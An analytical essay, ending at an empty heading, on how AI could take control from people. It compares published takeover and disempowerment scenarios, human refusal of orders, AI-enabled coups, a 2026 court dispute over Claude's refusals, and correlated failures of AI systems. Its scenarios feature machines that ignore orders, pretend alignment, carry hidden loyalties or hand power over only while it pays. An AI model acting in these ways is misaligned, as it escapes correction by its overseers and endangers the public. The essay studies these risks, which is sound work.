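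People might suffer badly without anyone attacking them if AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials and push the price of necessities beyond what they can pay. Chin uses a scenario of gradual disempowerment to model gradual loss of control as a series of steps: capable AI spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and finally they can't afford to survive. Chin doesn't mention the police in these steps, but people who can't afford food will often try to take it. If most of the population is starving next to full warehouses, someone must be guarding the warehouses. This ending therefore still requires a force willing to protect property from starving people.

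### A collapse in which people keep their weapons

Kasirzadeh's scenario for accumulative risk looks much like the mess that Christiano thought more likely than his own orderly story. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its social harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic destabilisation. It is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals can break into household devices such as mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices have already attacked power grids.

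Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause economic crashes, which lead to protests and riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Small errors in AI systems get worse in the turmoil and spread to healthcare and communications. With every government busy at home, nobody can organise a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. States or armed groups act out of desperation or opportunism, and may use AI weapons without legal limits.

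In Kasirzadeh's story, coercive power splits among many human groups but never passes to machines. Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack "orchestrated" but doesn't name the attacker, and the wars that follow are between people, with no AI system in command of an army. People lose control only in the sense that nobody can steer society as a whole any more.

It is therefore less obvious why the collapse should be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports the claim that a shock can spread quickly, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be irreversible. Survivors of the perfect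 storm could at least start rebuilding without having to fight the machines, unlike survivors of Christiano's 2019 cascade.

### Armies built in plain view

Some stories about abrupt takeover describe weapons more explicitly. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues from April 2025, armed machines build up openly during a contest between the United States and China, before AI takes over. People know the machines exist but are wrong about whose side they are on. In Christiano's second story, by contrast, people can't tell which factories make weapons. Chin bases his model of sudden loss of control on a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out. He notes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically don't spell out the physical steps, so gradual stories are not the only ones that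 are vague about force.

An automated army can also kill everyone while following its orders. Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's arsenals and threaten total retaliation against any attack. One country's system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. Having people make the final decision doesn't help in his example, because they have public instructions to retaliate and the system has given them false information. He also imagines a slow war in which each side reluctantly builds more and more lethal robots to hunt the other side's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left. More obedient machines would not prevent either war, though Critch thinks a slow war might be less likely to end in extinction because it leaves more time for someone to make peace.

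### The endings side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the author leaves the point open, and "inferred" marks a reading that goes beyond the author's words.

| Story | Who holds the weapons beforehand? | What triggers the transfer? | Is there violence? | Who notices? | When could people last have reversed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Increasingly automated security forces under nominal human command | A shock that starts a cascade, or no visible event | A great deal in the cascade; not necessarily after the ignored order | Everyone in the cascade; otherwise leaders, when an order has no effect | Before a correlated automation failure became unrecoverable |
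| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | An automated army and automated law enforcement that people cannot understand | The systems for detecting problems break down; the immediate cause is not stated | Yes, against people who would intervene | No report shows it, though experts are not surprised | While people still understood enough to shut the factories down, ideally together with China (inferred) |
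| Production Web, slow versions | Not stated; governments can still consider a civil war | No single event; defences and dependence build up | Not stated; governments avoid a civil war | Everyone, too late | Before a shutdown would have meant civil war (inferred) |
| Production Web, fast version | Nuclear-armed states, while automated organisations acquire drones | A disarmament deal brokered by an automated organisation | Threats against some leaders | Some executives and government agencies early on; everyone else too late | In the first months, before the defended facilities (inferred) |
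| Kulveit and colleagues | The state, through AI-run security forces | No single event | Not stated | Not stated; prosperity may hide the loss | Not stated; perhaps before the state could forestall any revolt (inferred) |
| Kasirzadeh | States and armed groups | No transfer; a cyberattack triggers the collapse | Yes, riots and wars between people | Everyone | Not stated; before the cyberattack (inferred) |

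An earlier classification, *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* by Sam Clarke and Samuel Dylan Martin (September 2021), sorts stories mainly by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. Christiano's second story and the slow Production Web look alike on the first two criteria, since both involve many systems and no sudden jump. They differ in what people know. In the Production Web, everyone eventually learns the truth but can't act on it, whereas in Christiano's story a trustworthy warning might have been useful until quite late, but nobody could produce one.

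In both stories, people could probably still have used force at the last good opportunity, but they had reasons not to. In one, stopping alone would have meant falling behind China, and in the other, closing the factories would have meant fighting fellow citizens who live off them. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect states to automate their defence for fear of falling behind states that do.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the authors did not work independently. Christiano says a broader community shaped his story by gradually refining earlier stories. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh.

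## What is lost when machines replace soldiers and police who can refuse orders?

A government that relies on human soldiers and police has to keep enough of them willing to obey. Kulveit and colleagues think this keeps governments connected to human values in two ways. First, a government can't antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Second, whole organisations or individuals within the forces can use their own judgment and refuse particular orders.

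Dependence on recruits can restrain a government before it gives any order. A president who knows that a third of her soldiers grew up in one province will hesitate to starve it, and historians may never learn that she considered doing so. Restraint is easier to see when soldiers or police refuse an order, because a regiment stays in its barracks or a policeman lowers his rifle.

Governments can weaken the ties between police and the population by recruiting foreigners, and replacing police with machines would remove those ties entirely. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy has long recruited police from Sunni communities abroad, including in Pakistan, and few of those men had relatives in the mostly Shia crowds that protested in 2011.

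Human forces guarantee only that nobody can use coercive power on a large scale without the cooperation of a fairly large number of people. They do not guarantee good government. Chile's army could overthrow an elected president in 1973 because soldiers can disobey. Kulveit and colleagues count the threat of a coup among the checks on the worst abuses, but a coup can also remove a government that abuses nobody.

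### Why rulers bargained with the people they needed

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, whose *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) explains how war shaped European government. To survive, rulers needed men, money and food for their armies, but people hid their sons and their grain, rioted and refused to pay. Rulers crushed some of this resistance, but they also made deals, accepting that assemblies could vote on taxes and, much later, granting pensions and wider political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that states needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to pay for schools and extend the vote.

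Rulers do not always bargain with the people they need. Russian tsars raised enormous armies of serfs by making deals with the serfs' landlords. In Tilly's account, the terms depended on who controlled what the ruler wanted and how easily they could withhold it.

The closest parallel to automation in Tilly's book comes from the decades after 1945, when many new states received weapons, training and money from the United States or the Soviet Union. Their rulers had less need to bargain with citizens for military resources, and Tilly thought this helped to explain why soldiers ran so many of these states. The rulers still depended on human soldiers, so they had to keep their officers happy even if they could ignore everyone else. A ruler with an automated army might not have to please officers either.

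One objection is that rights can outlast the bargain that produced them. France and Germany stopped drafting young men after the Cold War, and neither took away anyone's vote. These cases are mildly reassuring, but both countries still needed volunteers to serve in their armies and taxpayers to fund them. No state has yet managed without soldiers and taxpayers at the same time, so there is no direct evidence of what a government does once it can.

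### Do defections decide who wins?

If refusal matters, popular movements should succeed more often when the security forces stop obeying. The best-known data come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compare 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

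Chenoweth and Stephan count a defection only when security forces stop carrying out orders on a large scale. After adjusting statistically for other differences between campaigns, they find that campaigns are considerably more likely to succeed when such defections occur. Large nonviolent campaigns are also more likely to produce defections. One explanation they offer is that a larger crowd has more ties to the police and soldiers facing it, who may hold back to avoid hurting relatives.

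It is hard to tell from these data whether defections cause victory. Soldiers pay attention to who is winning, and an officer who expects a new government soon has good reason not to shoot its supporters. In that case the movement's success causes his defection. A campaign's size could also cause both the defections and the victory. Statistical models can partly adjust for size, but nobody has a good measure of what thousands of soldiers expected to happen in 1920 or 1979.

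The possibility that defectors may have been opportunists weakens the case that soldiers' consciences restrain governments more than it weakens the case that governments depend on soldiers. Even if every defector in the data were an opportunist, rulers would still have to worry about looking weak, because their forces might abandon them at the first sign of defeat, and unpopular rulers look weak more often than popular ones. An obedient machine has no career to protect under the next government, so it would keep defending a ruler whom every human officer had abandoned.

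### Moscow in 1991 and Beijing in 1989

Single cases can show what soldiers knew when they decided whether to obey. In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the republic's parliament building, and tens of thousands of people came to protect it.

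The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August with paratroopers, interior ministry troops and two KGB special units, Alpha and Vympel. Officers who looked at the crowd concluded that an attack would kill many people. Alpha and Vympel didn't attack, and the other units stayed away. Participants disagree about who refused first and how openly. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. In the morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

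Alpha was willing to use violence. It helped storm the presidential palace in Kabul in 1979, and it was in Vilnius in January 1991, when Soviet forces killed 14 civilians. Gorbachev later denied ordering the Vilnius attack, and many of Alpha's men felt that the politicians had used and then disowned them. This gave them a selfish reason, besides any moral one, to distrust another order to attack civilians. The plotters were also hesitant and badly organised, so Alpha may have guessed that they would lose. But the plotters still commanded the Soviet army, and it is hard to see how the parliament could have held out if the special units had attacked.

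Two years earlier, the Chinese army had obeyed orders to clear pro-democracy protesters from Tiananmen Square. On the night of 3 June 1989, troops shot their way through Beijing, killing at least hundreds of people and, by some estimates, thousands. In May, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, had refused to lead his troops into the capital to enforce martial law. The leadership removed him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went in without him and did some of the worst shooting.

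The first attempt to bring troops into Beijing, in May, failed because crowds surrounded the trucks and talked to the soldiers. The leadership pulled the units back and two weeks later sent in armed troops from several parts of the country. It had time to replace a general and find units that would shoot. The plotters in Moscow had only a few days and no obvious substitute for Alpha. These two cases suggest that a refusal stops a crackdown only if the government can't quickly find someone else to carry it out, and a government with machines could send another squadron in minutes.

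### How many people does a crackdown need?

Automation can remove this check well before machines have replaced every soldier. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 troops, 500 of whom would fire on an unarmed crowd. If clearing the capital takes 3,000, he will probably fail, because most of the people he needs will refuse. If drones let 30 people do the same job, he can pick the 30 most loyal of the 500, and the other 9,500 can no longer stop him by refusing.

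A force could therefore have a human officer in every control room and still have lost most of its ability to refuse orders. That ability depends on how many people must cooperate, who chooses them and how easily the ruler can replace them. Counting the human decisions left in the firing procedure would miss most of these factors.

Surveillance used to take even more people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff, as well as informants, to watch a population of 16 million. Some of those employees could have warned a neighbour or deliberately lost a file. AI systems that read messages and track faces could do much of this surveillance under a few dozen supervisors.

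An automated force still needs mechanics, suppliers and programmers, who can also refuse. But a mechanic who walks out during a crackdown won't ground the drones already in the air, and a programmer may not know what her code is for. Their refusal works best months or years before a crackdown, but the government then has time to look for other suppliers.

### Obedient machines and disobedient machines

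In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a small group could use obedient machines to seize a country. Seizing a country has always taken many helpers, and the need to persuade them has stopped or exposed many plots, but AI systems could do the helpers' work.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three developments that would make a coup easier. A head of state or company boss might insist on AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone might secretly build such loyalty into systems that appear to serve the public, where testers would struggle to find it. Or a few people might have sole access to AI systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. In a military coup, a president could order automated units to surround the legislature without needing any officer to agree.

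The machines in a coup like this obey one person, unlike those in Christiano's scenario, which ignore an order and obey nobody. Better alignment techniques would make machines less likely to ignore orders, but would also make a coup easier if the machines aim to do what their commander wants.

Human soldiers protect against both a ruler who abuses her power and machines that stop obeying her, because soldiers don't run on the machines' software and don't always do what the ruler wants. They may refuse a president's order to shoot protesters, and she can send them to disable an automated brigade that ignores her. Once no effective human force is left, obedient machines would give her more power over other people than any ruler has had, and nobody would be able to stop the machines if they disobeyed.

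The machines could also obey for years and then stop. Kulveit and colleagues write that one attraction of AI for a government is that AI systems, if it can control them, won't build independent power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction. This would especially appeal to a dictator, since human officers who do these things are often the ones who overthrow dictators. But if he disbands the human army to protect himself from his generals, he also gets rid of the people who could have protected him from the machines. To all turn on him at once, the machines would have to solve a coordination problem much like the one human plotters face.

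A successful coup would be some evidence that the machines obey the general who ordered it, since they would have captured the country and handed it to him. It would be strong evidence if they could easily have kept the country for themselves. But an influence-seeking system would also hand over power if it still had more to gain from the general's favour than from rebelling. The general would be testing the machines' obedience when they already held the capital and he couldn't trust the human units that might check on them.

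### Could machines refuse on our behalf?

One proposed remedy, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour, is to build military AI that refuses to help with a coup or obey other unlawful orders. This could restore part of what human soldiers provide. If a president ordered such drones to fire on a peaceful march, they would stay on the ground. She couldn't turn to others willing to obey, as China's leaders did when General Xu refused, because every copy would refuse.

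A machine that can refuse unlawful orders has to judge which orders are unlawful, and sometimes its judgment will overrule its commander's. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be president and order the same drones to protect them from the other. Human officers have no perfect answer either, and armies sometimes split over such disputes. Thousands of copies of one AI model would probably all choose the same side, so whoever trained the model might have settled the election without meaning to.

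To a commander, a machine's principled refusal also looks much like the start of a rebellion. A defence minister might order an automated brigade to seize a television station and find that the vehicles stay where they are. The brigade may have concluded correctly that the order is illegal, it may have misread the law, or it may have its own reasons for keeping her away from the station. She can ask it why, but it would say the order was illegal in all three cases. If her government has accepted that machines sometimes refuse orders, it can no longer rely on disobedience, the simplest warning sign that it is losing control.

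Letting machines refuse orders is safer if they may only decline to act. Drones that stay on the ground are much less dangerous than drones that arrest a president they classify as a criminal. But inaction can still do great harm. If an air defence system stands down during a missile attack, a city could be destroyed.

Someone also has to be able to retrain the machine, because its training will contain mistakes. If the president can do this on her own authority, the machine will refuse only the orders she lets it refuse. If nobody can do it, the mistakes can't be corrected, and people have already lost control of a weapon. Splitting the authority between, say, the president, the courts and the legislature avoids both outcomes, as long as those institutions stay independent of one another. Human soldiers don't pose this problem in the same form, because no president can quickly change the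 moral judgment of her whole army.

### How much refusal was left in late 2026?

In late 2026, every large army still had people who could refuse orders. The United States alone had about 1.3 million people on active duty, and US military law requires them to obey only lawful orders. But US policy was moving towards weapons that can act with fewer people's approval.

The Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2023, requires designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). This wording leaves open how much judgment is appropriate. A commander might exercise it only once, when she sends out a group of drones, rather than each time one of them fires. It is also unclear which weapons such rules should cover.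 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive. According to AP, his memo told the department to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the memo calls for systems that are "steerable and controllable". Such systems would reduce the danger of disobedient machines but do little about a commander who gives an unlawful order, because a machine that carried out the order would be respecting the chain of command. The memo also forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans, but such a rule needs people who are willing and able to enforce it.

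The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets is more specific about what people will do. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision says that a human currently initiates each action, but it envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

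Having a soldier monitor attacks instead of starting them would change what she has to do to refuse. If the system waits for her to start an attack, she can stop it by doing nothing. If the system starts the attack itself, she has to notice what is happening, decide that it is wrong and intervene in time. One purpose of the change is to speed up operations, which would leave her less time to do this. A frightened or undecided soldier would probably do nothing, which would prevent the first kind of attack but allow the second.

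The document describes a possible future and notes that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that is accurate, a person could still refuse in 2026 by not acting.

The Pentagon was also reorganising around these weapons. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reported on 30 September that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned a twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would set up its own component. A new headquarters gives autonomous weapons a permanent place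 in the budget and officers whose careers depend on them, though it doesn't by itself take anyone out of a decision.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most public refusal of 2026 came from a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and would not let vendors dictate operational uses. On 27 February, the Trump administration moved to bar federal contractors from using Claude. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved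 for foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon had a democratic argument. Voters can't remove a software company's executives the way they can remove a president, and it isn't obvious that those executives should decide how an army fights. A soldier who refuses an order is also unelected, but under the law she is supposed to refuse only unlawful orders, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out uses that might be legal. The counterargument, for people who worry about automated armies, is that if drones replace soldiers, the people who build the drones may be among the last whose cooperation a government needs.

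Two courts reached different results because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked one designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. Lin also found that the company had no secret access to its models once they were running in national security systems, so it could not have switched Claude off from outside when it disapproved of an operation. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. On her reading of the law, the government may not punish a company for refusing publicly, but the refusal covers only that company's product.

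On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and its reasons concerned refusal by the machine itself. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and held that the law did not require bad intent by the company.

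Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates.

Under this ruling, a machine's ability to refuse counts as a security risk, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same ability in a human soldier is a safeguard. The Pentagon's fear is sensible, because soldiers under fire need their equipment to work, and a model that refuses a task could get them killed. But if a supplier can lose its military business because its model sometimes declines a task, other suppliers have a reason to sell models that never do.

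On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in late November. On 18 November, the government urged the court to decline, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because, since 2018, the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. If Anthropic won, suppliers could turn down military uses of their models with less fear of retaliation, but the Pentagon could still buy from a company that had no objection.

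## Why would many automated systems fail at the same time?

The fewer soldiers an army keeps, the more it matters whether its machines fail one at a time or all at once. An army can lose drones to ordinary faults every day and keep working, because other drones take over while mechanics repair the broken ones. For a story to end in a general breakdown, far more machines must fail together than would by chance, though this doesn't require any of them to have goals.

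Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a flaw or suffer the same shock. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen split the cause into a root cause, which starts the trouble, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to it. For example, two pressure sensors on a gas pipe might both stop working because dirt (the root cause) blocks the small opening through which they both read the pressure (the coupling factor).

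Some definitions leave out cascades, in which one failure causes the next. An army can reduce the danger of a shared flaw by buying different kinds of drone, but this may not stop a cascade if each kind depends on the others to work.

### Why more backups may not help

The beta-factor model, which the engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, shows how much a small shared risk matters. β is the share of each system's failures that have a common cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every system at once. If each of n systems fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is about

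βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that all n systems happen to fail separately.

Suppose, for illustration, that five drone fleets guard a capital, that any one of them could do the job alone, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If β, the share of each fleet's failures that hit every fleet at once, is 0, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 10 billion. If β is 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times higher. Adding more fleets then barely helps, because the chance that all fail is already about 1 in 925 with two fleets and is still about 1 in 1,000 with a hundred.

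The international standard IEC 61508 gives β values for industrial safety equipment of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the computers that make decisions, and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for parts such as valves. Engineers choose a value with a checklist of 37 questions, but Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the questions are ambiguous and the scores somewhat arbitrary. It is unclear what β would be for armed drones. If a whole fleet ran the same program, β for software faults could be close to 100 per cent, because every copy would make the same mistake in the same situation. However, the drones would rarely all be in the same situation.

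The assumption that a common cause disables everything is also crude. In the binomial failure rate model, a later alternative, a shock reaches every component, but each has some chance of surviving. This difference could be decisive for an army, because if a third of its drones survived, they might be enough to restore order.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for common-cause failures among components that have the same job, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Armies tend to standardise all four, because identical equipment is cheaper to buy and easier to repair. AI may increase the risk if many weapons run on a few large models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring system can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than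 separate, less consistent judgments, because its failures coincide. Similarly, each branch of an army could sensibly pick the best model on the market, leaving the whole army dependent on one model.

Buying automated systems from several companies may not prevent them from failing at the same time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 language models and the other 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. This happened 60 per cent of the time in the smaller collection, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the larger one, it happened 42 per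 cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent at random. Two models shared wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design, but also if both were accurate overall.

Two models, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related. An army that bought from both companies could therefore get much less variety than it expected.

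Researchers can't easily say how much agreement between models is too much. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the answer depends on how much agreement they would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they include. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even students who had never met would agree on them more often than random guessers. Kim and colleagues' study also took its questions from MMLU, a test with some errors in its answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, which may exaggerate the agreement between accurate models.

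*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tests 38 models on ten groups of questions and scores each pair on shared mistakes. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. The scoring adjusts for tempting answers by looking at what other models chose. The study also uses a file compression program to measure how much the models' writing has in common, since the program can shrink two texts further when they share patterns. Pairs whose writing had the most in common scored 0.167 on average, and pairs with the least in common scored 0.086. An army could therefore choose suppliers whose models fail more independently without seeing inside the models, but some shared failures would remain. The adjustment may also hide part of the problem, since it treats a mistake common to nearly all models as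 normal.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. But forecasters who reason well and independently would also have correlated errors, because an unlikely event surprises all of them.

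None of these tests involves a weapon. The closest evidence comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), in which AI systems wrote software that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The study repeated a 1986 experiment that had used human programmers. It produced 48 working programs, written with tools from several companies and in three programming languages, and ran each on a million test cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 cases, but they did so on 429. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the instructions called for the smallest circle that contained them.

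Ron and colleagues also let groups of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program made, but not mistakes that two of the three shared. Any wrong output counted as a failure, so the results do not show how often the programs would have launched without reason or failed to launch when they should have.

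The 1986 programmers also shared many mistakes, though they worked separately at two universities. Human armies have common-cause failures too, such as a bad doctrine that every officer learned at the same academy. But soldiers can tell one another what is going wrong and try something else the same day, whereas a fleet of drones may have to wait for an update.

### Do safety methods fail together?

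An army that accepts some shared flaws in its drones might rely on several safety methods to catch them. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether such methods would fail under the same conditions. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

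They compare seven alignment methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheaper methods are training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's analysis, all three could fail under five of the seven conditions:

- The model's abilities grow too great, or too suddenly, for its supervisors.
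- The model learns early to pretend that it shares its makers' goals.
- Later training on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely.
- Judging its work is about as hard as doing the work.
- It behaves well in training but carries the lesson over badly to new situations.

Six of the seven methods are vulnerable to the last condition. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world, so it would be poorly suited to controlling a drone. Dung and Mai also see promise in combining debate between AI systems with direct changes to a model's internal representations, since each makes up for most of the other's weaknesses.

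The analysis is exploratory, and its entries are judgments about what could go wrong, not measurements of how often it does. Even if two methods could both fail when a model pretends to be aligned, they might not fail on the same models. But the analysis makes it doubtful that buying drones from two suppliers would make an army much safer if both suppliers had trained their models in much the same way.

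### Shocks and cascades

Systems with no shared flaw can still fail together if one event puts them all in conditions they can't handle. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The generators had no defects, but most of them stood where the water could reach them.

Many AI systems could fail at once in conditions far enough from their training, such as a sandstorm, heavy jamming or an enemy who has painted his trucks to look like ambulances. Some evidence suggests that AI failures coincide more in unusual conditions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. On ordinary test inputs, 66 per cent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict.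 On extreme inputs, such as the largest number the rules allowed, the figure was 72 per cent, and programs by the same model became especially alike in their failures.

Voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent of it when one model had written them all. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Both results may be right for their own kind of task, because a program can go wrong in many more ways than the answer to a multiple-choice question can.

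Unlike programs written for a contest, an army's drones face an enemy that will search for conditions in which they fail. Once the enemy finds a trick that fools one drone, it can use the same trick on thousands. An estimate of β from peacetime accidents could therefore be much too low for a war.

In a cascade, one failure causes the next, so the later failures do not require a shared flaw or a common outside shock. On 14 August 2003, a few power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. Their load moved to other lines, which overheated or shut down in turn, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A software fault had silenced the alarms in one control room, so the operators did not realise what was happening in time to cut off a small area and save the rest.

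In Christiano's 2019 story, a local shock sets off a cascade of failures. A military version might begin with an air defence system that wrongly reports an attack. Other systems fire at the supposed attackers, the debris and radio traffic confuse more sensors, and supply vehicles turn back from what looks like a battle. Each system might be responding reasonably to the information it has. Armies can prevent this by putting gaps between systems, for example by requiring a person to confirm a report before other systems can act on it. But connecting sensors directly to weapons saves time, and the armies that would have to accept these gaps want to save that time.

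### How people recovered from the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in hospitals, airlines and many other organisations. According to Microsoft's figure, cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. One part of the company's Falcon security software was written to use 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. This caused no trouble for months because tests and early updates accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never read it. The July update made the software read the 21st value, which did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking updates had approved the update because it was also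 designed for 21 values. The company then sent the update out without trying it on a small group of customers first.

The safeguards were part of this shared flaw. The checking program made the same wrong assumption as the update, and the computers crashed because of software their owners had installed to protect them.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file, and if a disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key. A company that kept its keys on a crashed server had to repair the server first. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the affected product's Windows installations were back online by 24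 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, which was within the normal weekly variation.

People recovered largely because so much else still worked. Over 99 per cent of Windows devices were unaffected, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file. The crashes were obvious, and within hours CrowdStrike knew the cause and told its customers what to do. Technicians could look up the instructions, phone colleagues and drive to work, and the computers did nothing to stop them from making repairs.

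### What if the broken machines are armed?

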